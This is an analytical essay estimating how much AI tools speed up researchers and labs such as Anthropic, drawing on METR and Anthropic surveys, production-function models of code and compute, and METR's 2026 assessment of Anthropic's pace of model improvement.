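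In a separate survey of 18 staff, one person thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. This is also a reason to give less weight to quick answers to a Slack poll.

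### METR's survey and the difference between speed and value

METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, among them 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked one question about speed and three about value:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
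- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answers on value were between 1.4x and 2x, and the median on speed was 3x.

METR gives an example of how the two can differ. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours. The whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report a 3.9x speedup.

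But the website is a Cadillac task. If it is worth about as much as four hours of ordinary work, the week is no more valuable than it would have been without AI. If it is worth three times that, the week is 1.2 times as valuable. METR had expected many cases like this, but the gap between the survey's answers on speed and value was smaller than it expected.

In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs they had put off. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about 16% of everything they did was work that would not otherwise have happened. If people were getting 1.5 times as much done and those shares apply to their output, then nearly half of the extra output was work they would otherwise have skipped, and the rest of their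 output was only about 1.26 times what it had been. Some of the new work may have been very useful, such as the additional experiments that Anthropic's pre-training team ran.

METR's value questions are closer to what matters for research, but they are harder to answer. Someone who says their last month of work would have taken two months without AI should also say that, without AI, the month would have produced half as much value. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between people's answers to those two questions. It also expected to get larger numbers from the question about copies, because teams waste effort on coordination, but the answers did not clearly show this.

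METR found participants on GitHub, in academic directories, on X and through its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample is far from random. It paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average. Those who used AI more reported larger gains, so a survey that attracts enthusiasts will give higher medians.

METR looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and could not confirm any of their answers. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because they credited agents with abilities that did not match its own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information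 to judge the remaining two.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. This may be because they do different work or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. They also know METR's finding that developers overestimate their speedups, which could have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. METR leans weakly towards thinking it made them more accurate. METR found from records of their work that some staff save a lot of time on particular tasks with Claude Code, but they may still not think AI makes their work as a whole much more valuable.

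METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, which is consistent with a substantial benefit. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and because employers get most of the benefit.

### Whether a biased survey can still show a trend

Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points, and people surveyed in 2026 may be making similar mistakes. Lifland and his co-authors accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the rise in reported uplift is still informative unless the bias has grown significantly. Kokotajlo's own estimate of current coding uplift is 2x, half of what the Mythos poll found, so he evidently trusts the direction of the answers more than their level.

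The argument is sound about the direction of the change, but the size of the rise depends on what stays constant. METR's developers believed AI had sped them up by 1.25x, the same as the Sonnet 4.5 median, but their measured speedup was 0.84x, a slowdown. The table applies that error to both of Anthropic's polls in two different ways. It is only an illustration, because Anthropic's researchers had better tools than METR's developers and did different work.

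| What stays constant | 1.25x becomes | 4x becomes |
|---|---|---|
| People overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5 | 0.84x | 2.7x |
| People understate the time they need by 39 percentage points | 0.84x | 1.6x |

In the second row, someone who reports 4x believes the work takes 25% of the time it used to. Adding 39 percentage points makes it 64%, and 1/0.64 is about 1.6x. A reader of Redwood Research's essay proposed a similar correction and arrived at "maybe somewhere up to 1.5x". Uplift rises in both rows, but by very different amounts, and a single trial with 16 developers is not enough to tell which correction is right. The error sometimes runs in the opposite direction, as it did for the freelancers in the Copilot experiment.

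There is also good reason to expect the bias to grow. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. On that basis, the academic with the website would answer 3.9x, but would have answered 1.9x if AI had made the website only 10 times as fast to build. Better AI doubles the answer without making the website any more valuable. The gap between speed and value therefore widens as AI improves, even if people become no more optimistic.

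Other changes could make the bias larger or smaller. As people forget what working without AI was like, they find it harder to compare their work with "zero AI assistance". METR's trial also became well known, and other people may have lowered their estimates because of it, as METR's staff perhaps did. In that case, the true rise would be steeper than the reported one.

Two surveys asked the same people the same question about different dates, which keeps the make-up of the sample fixed. In METR's survey, the median value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain over working without AI grew about 3.3 times in a year, from 0.3 to 1. In Anthropic's survey, 132 staff reported a rise from 1.2x to 1.5x over the year to August 2025, so the gain grew 2.5 times. Both rates are much slower than the twelvefold growth in seven months that comes from treating the Sonnet 4.5 and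 Mythos polls as one series. However, METR's respondents mostly work outside the leading labs, and Anthropic's answered before the newest models existed, so both surveys could miss a real acceleration inside Anthropic in early 2026.

These comparisons depend on memory, which makes the 1.3x for March 2025 hard to interpret. Developers in METR's first trial, which took place around that month, expected a speedup of 1.32x before they started. A year later, after the trial's result had become widely known, the survey's participants gave almost the same number. They may have had a real gain of 1.3x in their own work, or they may have remembered what people believed in early 2025.

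METR's respondents gave a median forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x would then grow by half in a year, after more than tripling the year before, so they expected AI's contribution to their work to grow more slowly. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5x to 4x over roughly the same period. The two figures measure different things, but the respondents clearly did not expect such a large increase for themselves.

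### Faster work and faster progress

Lifland distrusted the five estimates behind AI 2027's starting figure because even an accurate answer about someone's own work does not give the speed of the company's research. Respondents were asked for the "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". Judging by their other answers, Lifland thought at least two of them had not understood the difference between faster labour and faster progress. He would have discounted the estimates less if people had explained how they got from faster labour to faster progress.

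The word "productivity" in that question makes the confusion more likely, and Anthropic's polls use it too. Anthropic does distinguish individual uplift from overall progress when it interprets the answers. It writes that a 4x uplift for individuals would speed up its overall progress by less than 2x, because testing promising ideas still requires computing power.

The difference also helps reconcile two figures from February 2026. The median answer in the Opus 4.6 poll was 2x, while Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. If Amodei meant the overall pace of progress, then under Redwood Research's rule of thumb his figure implies a researcher uplift of about 1.4x to 1.6x, and an uplift of 2x implies an overall pace of about 1.3x. Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears once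 both figures describe the same quantity. The rest could easily come from overestimates by staff or the roughness of Amodei's figure.

By the same rule, the value uplifts of 1.4x to 2x in METR's survey would correspond to progress multipliers between 1.2x and just under 1.5x, if a lab's researchers gained as much as METR's respondents believed they did. The top of that range is close to the 1.5x that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain for early 2026. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's researchers implies a multiplier of only about 1.27x. The 4x from the Mythos poll, if it really were a researcher uplift, would imply 2.15x, slightly more than OpenBrain gets from its latest Agent-1 in January 2027. The description of that Slack poll is only two sentences long, and depending on how one reads it, Anthropic in April 2026 was either well behind the scenario or most of a year ahead of it.

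## How faster coding turns into faster research

Amdahl's law applies to modest gains in coding speed just as it does to the superhuman coder's 100x:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding took a share s of a researcher's time before AI, and AI makes coding k times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. For example, if coding took half the time and becomes 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. No coding speedup can bring it above 2 times, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

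*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an April 2025 essay, argued that the scenario depends on escaping this limit. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion thread about the essay, one contributor gave the example that if AI barely helps with activities that make up 1% of the work, progress can speed up by at most 100x. That would rule out the 250x and 2,000x speedups at the scenario's last milestones. The limit on the early speedups is much lower, because perhaps half of a researcher's work isn't coding.

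The same contributor granted that an AI could partly compensate by choosing experiments extremely well. Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the same objection to the limit. The objection holds wherever extra code can replace something else. For example, if Marta can quickly build a tool that checks every run for errors, she spends less time puzzling over odd results. The objection fails where each step needs a fixed amount of something that code can't supply, such as a judgement about which result to believe.

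The cases in between depend on the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other work. For a researcher who divides time sensibly, Kwa gives this formula:

researcher uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here β is coding's share of working time before AI, g is the coding uplift and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If coding took half of working time before AI and the coding uplift is 10x, the formula gives a researcher uplift of 1.8x when σ is 0, 3.2x when σ is 1 and 5.5x when σ is 2.

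### Kwa's estimate from the volume of code

A coding uplift alone therefore leaves researcher uplift very uncertain. In a July 2026 note, Kwa instead starts from the amount of code people produce, because this also reflects how they choose to spend their time. Kwa uses Anthropic's figure of 8x, which the company thinks almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula that multiplies the inputs together:

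research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Suppose AI lets researchers write eight times as much code, each line is worth as much as before, and AI doesn't help with their other work. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is coding's share of the job. If coding is half the job, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Marta's case follows the same rule, since four times the code made her twice as productive.

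The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI is roughly the median of what people tell Kwa is reasonable, and Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary it. If coding took 30% of their time, the same 8x coding speedup gives a 1.87x research speedup, while a 70% share gives 4.3x. The research speedup exceeds 2x only if coding took more than a third of their time.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also fixes the elasticity at 1. Kwa relaxes this with a more general function, in which code and other work can be anything from strict complements, like left and right shoes, to near-perfect substitutes, like butter and margarine. One might expect the answer to swing widely. With coding at half the job, it hardly moves:

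| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding uplift implied by 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

An eightfold increase in code implies a similar research speedup whether code is a good or poor substitute for other research work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster will shift their time towards the other work. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI had made them enormously faster per hour. That frees a lot of time, but each extra line of code is worth little. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more of their time coding. Part of the eightfold increase then comes from those extra hours, so the speedup per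 hour is smaller, but each extra line is worth more.

The cancellation is so close because 8 happens to be near e², or 7.39. For elasticities close to 1, Kwa finds that

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

where M is the increase in code output. The middle bracket is zero when ln M is 2. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 raises the uplift by about 2%.

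The estimate will depend more on the elasticity if code output keeps growing. At 20 times the old output, the same equations give 3.4x to 6.0x for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. Kwa notes that if Anthropic's output was growing exponentially, it had already passed 10x by the end of June 2026.

The 8x is also evidence about the elasticity. If Amdahl's law held strictly and coding were half the job, sensible researchers would never produce more than twice their old amount of code, because they would spend the time saved on the rest of the job. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that coding has sped up by less than 23x and still takes more than 17% of people's time at Anthropic, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

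That is twice the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for the steps from writing code to releasing it. If 0.25 also applied to a lab, eight times as much code would require a coding speedup of well over 100x, unless much of the code were nearly worthless.

### Code that matters and code that doesn't

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as Marta's plotting scripts, more than high-stakes code, such as the training code she checks line by line. Kwa's next version separates the two kinds of code and treats them as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. It assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

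| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

Kwa rejects shares outside this range as implausible, which gives the overall result of 2.33x to 2.66x. Oddly, the uplift is higher when there is less low-stakes code. This is because low-stakes code then needs a very large speedup to multiply the total by eight, and the cube-root assumption gives high-stakes code a large speedup as well.

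Without that link, the uplift is lower. If half of all coding was high-stakes and AI didn't speed it up, but made low-stakes coding 64 times as fast, Kwa's equations give an uplift of 1.78x. Kwa considers such an uneven speedup unlikely, partly because people now write very little code by hand.

### What would bring the estimate below 2x

If Anthropic's 8x count overstates useful code by more than a factor of two, the real increase is below 4x, and the simple version gives an uplift below 2x, the square root of 4. A smaller overstatement is enough to bring the version with two kinds of code below 2x. Kwa's rough correction for wordier AI code cuts the 8x to about 4.4x, which gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

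Code that is barely worth having would reduce the estimate further. The model accounts for some of this by giving extra code diminishing value, but it can't account for people who misjudge what is worth writing. It infers the value of code from how researchers spend their time, and that inference fails if they code because it has become fun or because the company expects it. Kwa suspects that this problem gets worse as coding gets faster, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a fairly constant factor.

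Other errors bias the 2.83x estimate downward. Kwa assumed that AI does not speed up reading, planning or interpreting results. If it makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises to 3.22x. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, agreed that 2x is plausible but thought Kwa was reading too much into one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. By Kwa's formula, that is an uplift of only 1.6x. Rush also thought it wasn't clear enough which employees the average covers.

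Both Rush's numbers and the ones that would refute them are guesses. The note shows convincingly that the uncertainty about elasticity hardly matters at 8x. It can't show this for the uncertainty about code quality or coding's share of the job, and either could move the estimate from one side of 2x to the other.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who are 2.83 times as productive still share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt set out the rule of thumb that Redwood Research uses for this step:

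algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means how fast everyone works. The exponents add up to 1, so making people and experiments both three times as fast makes progress three times as fast. With the chips unchanged, Kwa's 2.83x gives a progress multiplier of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. The lab's overall pace would rise to about 1.5x, because Greenblatt attributes a third of progress to larger training runs. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace.

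Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. These would turn the 2.83x into 1.37x and 2.07x, respectively.

AI 2027 had assumed something very similar. To estimate the effect of a later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast on the same chips and concluded that algorithmic progress would be 7 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.57. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Greenblatt describes the rule as a simplified version, with different constants, of the AI Futures Project's later model.

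The AI Futures Project's later model gives a smaller research speedup from faster coding. It adds computing power for experiments as a separate input, which by itself delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Further gains in coding matter less and less as the lab runs short of chips for experiments. By Redwood Research's reading of the model, everyone would have to work about 8 times as fast to double the overall pace, compared with 5.3 times under Greenblatt's rule.

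The model also measures AI's contribution in extra coders rather than speed. It takes the square root of the multiple of coders to find the equivalent speedup, so four times as many coders are worth as much as a team working twice as fast. Some estimates put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, which would make four times the coders worth a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.5x. These exponents apply to any claim that AI is like having several times the staff, but not to Kwa's 2.83x, which is already a speedup.

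Labs' budgets provide a rough check on Greenblatt's weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a lab which buys its inputs efficiently will spend on each in proportion to its exponent. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Money buys more researchers, not faster ones, so the square-root rule halves Greenblatt's middle exponent for researchers from 0.55 to 0.275. Against 0.45 for computing power, that implies spending 38% of the budget on people, which is close to a third. His low exponent would imply 18% and his high one 54%. The middle value therefore fits best, although the estimate dates from 2024 and labs may not spend efficiently.

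### What a 1.5x multiplier requires

The same formulas show how much more useful code the scenario's 1.5x progress multiplier requires. With an exponent of 0.55, researcher uplift must be 1.5^(1/0.55), or about 2.1x. If coding was half the job and AI helps with nothing else, researchers must produce about 4.4 times (2.1²) as much useful code.

| Exponent on labour | Researcher uplift needed for 1.5x | Useful code needed for 1.5x | Researcher uplift needed for 4x |
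|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8x | 3.2x | 7x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 4.4x | 12x |
| 0.3 | 3.9x | 15x | about 100x |

The required uplift of 2.1x is slightly more than the 2x maximum under Amdahl's law when coding is half the work. So even the scenario's figure for early 2026 is possible only if the objection to Amdahl's law is at least partly right or AI helps with more than coding.

If the exponent is 0.55 and coding is half the job, Anthropic's 5.8x line count for the first quarter of 2026 gives a research multiplier of 1.6x if every line counts in full, and 1.4x after Kwa's correction for wordiness. The corrected count for the second quarter, about 4.4x, gives 1.5x. Under these middle assumptions, Anthropic was close to AI 2027's figure and at most a few months late.

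Other reasonable assumptions make a 1.5x research multiplier harder to reach. With an exponent of 0.3, even the uncorrected 8x yields only 1.37x. If coding was 30% of the job instead of half, reaching 1.5x takes about 12 times as much useful code at the middle exponent.

### The case that experiments are the tight constraint

Labs use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. A company would be unlikely to spend that much on computing power if skilled researchers could easily do without it.

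Experiments also need more compute as the main model grows, if methods have to be tested at close to full size. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the test and the main run in equal proportion. Small experiments can miss improvements that appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 a year at small scale.

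AI agents have not been good at saving computing power either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a test on a hard research problem that people had already optimised well. Agents using models from early 2026 made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, wasted computing power and spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. The same agents did many months' worth of useful work on large software projects where they could easily check the results.

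Gains on such easily checked work may also run out. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, a lab's efficiency depends on the total compute used by two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of hours. If both algorithms start out using the same amount of compute and AI cuts one's use to a tenth, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that algorithm can never bring the gain above 2x. The lab's progress speeds up, then stalls unless AI starts to help with the other algorithm too.

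### The case that labour can replace computing power

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same total computing power as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time to work in. Most people would expect it to make far less algorithmic progress. If they are right, labour must matter a lot when the supply of chips is fixed, and a lab with many more and much faster researchers should make more progress than today's labs do.

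The argument is effective against the view that chips alone set the pace of research, but it is weaker as a forecast because the returns need not be the same in both directions. For example, a kitchen with one cook and ten ovens would gain a lot from a second cook but very little from a twentieth.

Researchers' estimates about their own work also suggest that they could manage with fewer chips. In the Slack poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, AI safety researchers estimated that they would work 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of their computing power, and only 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at leading labs would work 0.4 times as fast with a tenth of the chips. Even that implies an exponent of only about 0.4 for computing power, leaving 0.6 for labour. But the poll had only six respondents, and safety research tends to need fewer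 chips than building a leading model.

Redwood Research thinks very fast engineers would speed up AI progress considerably even with mediocre judgement, because its understanding is that a lot of current progress comes from fairly unexciting research. AI can already write optimised code for a precisely specified experiment, which makes complicated designs practical, and it can cheaply test new ways of prompting a model. Lifland thinks labs with abundant labour could speed up by shifting to research that needs fewer chips, though the AI Futures Project's model leaves this out.

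### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the dispute with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The labs bought so many chips in response that pay became a smaller share of their costs, which implies that chips and people are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

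Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the lab's best model. Models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. Yet labs spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as would be expected if they couldn't replace them. This version gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

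Neither estimate deserves much trust. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Lacking data on research chips, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The 2.58 estimate changed completely when they allowed for the size of the labs' AI models, which shouldn't have happened if it came from the right statistical model.

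Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. In a note on their paper, METR (2026) describes the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop, and finds that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming.

The dispute matters more for some of the scenario's figures than for others. The table keeps Greenblatt's present weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but varies the elasticity between labour and computing power.

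| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Researcher uplift needed for a 1.5x multiplier | Researcher uplift needed for a 4x multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 0.5 | 2.5x | Out of reach |
| 1 | 2.1x | 12x |
| 2 | 2.0x | 8x |

Reaching the 1.5x multiplier of early 2026 takes roughly the same researcher uplift in every row but the first, and is impossible only if the elasticity is below about a third. The 4x multiplier of March 2027 depends far more on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers would raise the multiplier to only 2.2x, so a lab could match the scenario in 2026 and still be unable to match it in 2027.

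## Direct estimates of how much faster a lab is moving

Estimating research speed from line counts requires assumptions about how good the code is, how much of the job is coding, and how much researchers can do without more chips. A more direct approach is to measure how fast a lab's models are improving, compare that with their past rate, and then estimate how much of the change AI caused. The comparison gives the overall pace of progress, including the effect of buying more chips. AI's share is harder to isolate because labs that came to rely on AI in 2025 and 2026 were also hiring, buying chips, and changing how they train models.

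### Anthropic's statements about its own pace

Comparing models several years apart takes a scale that still works after the newest ones get full marks on the old tests. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method, item response theory, comes from exam design. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the known results:

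expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can compare an old model with a new one because models don't all have to take the same tests. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

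Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. It added that the acceleration was mostly in engineering execution, not research judgement. Kwa, who quotes the passage, notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind it.

Mythos Preview was still an unusually large step. Anthropic's earlier models had gained about 13.6 index points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only one point above the trend.

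Anthropic's next statements moved steadily towards a doubling. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that the speedup was below two, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

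The wording mattered because the company had by then made a doubling a threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also criticised the previous report, from February, finding that its staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do the research alone (METR, 2026).

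*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites two estimates of the speedup that Anthropic published in the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives at least 1.5x, and the card for a Haiku model gives about 1.7x. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

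### METR's estimate of twice the old pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and they published their findings a week later. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They received the unreleased models' scores but did not try the models themselves. They dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

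Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Its link to messier work is uncertain.

| Analysis of Anthropic's index | Pace since October 2025, against the earlier pace |
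|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a lab has barely sped up or is moving almost three times as fast. METR suggests that the 1.4x may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

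The team's judgement of 2x also drew on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity closest to AI 2027's progress multiplier. It also included details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that nothing obvious would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls that finding significant.

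Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR took no payment for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's contributions.

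### From 2x to 1.7x

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was making Anthropic's overall pace 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027. Because speedups multiply, one way to divide a doubling is to split the exponent, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x, for AI and 2^0.2, or 1.15x, for everything else. Taking 80% of the extra 100% gives 1.8x for AI instead, so the choice of method matters little here.

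An overall pace of 1.74x implies a progress multiplier of about 2.1x if algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, or about 2.5x if they account for half, as AI 2027 assumes.

Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the uplift to researchers' labour has to be the square of that, 4x to 9x. Cotra also adjusts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, which means that after some months researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. This adjustment brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10x, compared with 5.3x under Redwood Research's rule of thumb, which leaves it out.

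In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12x. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of 10x, but the match is weak evidence for either number. Her estimate could be substantially higher or lower, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff may also overestimate their speedup in such polls, as Redwood Research argued about the 4x figure from the Mythos poll.

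### What else could have sped Anthropic up

A lab accelerates only if an input starts growing faster than it used to or something new appears. If Anthropic had always doubled its chips every year and kept doing so, the old trend would already include the benefit.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change, which leaves the chips that run experiments. Tadepalli argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, labour accounts for only 55% of the combined effect if both inputs grow by the same extra factor. If METR's 80% is that combined effect, AI's direct share is 44%, which raises the overall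 pace by 2^0.44, or 1.36x.

The extra chips are arguably part of AI's effect, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy them without AI. But most arguments about how much a lab can speed up when its researchers work faster concern what AI adds to a fixed supply of chips, which excludes the extra ones. Tadepalli's argument also assumes that Anthropic responded to the incentive. Testing that would require figures for its experimental computing power over time.

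Hiring could have a similar effect. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Both could be right about their own teams, and the staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

A new training method is the rival explanation that best fits the public data. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the leading models' improvement had already sped up once, in 2024. Around then, OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public index roughly doubled, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025, when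 it roughly doubled too. Each company's rate had doubled only once, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same method later. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the frontier should now be improving at about four times its original rate.

Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch couldn't attribute the acceleration to a single cause, because labs were using both more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same months.

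METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are redacted. We can't settle this from the slope of the index, because a new method could sustain a faster pace for as long as a lab keeps finding ways to extend it.

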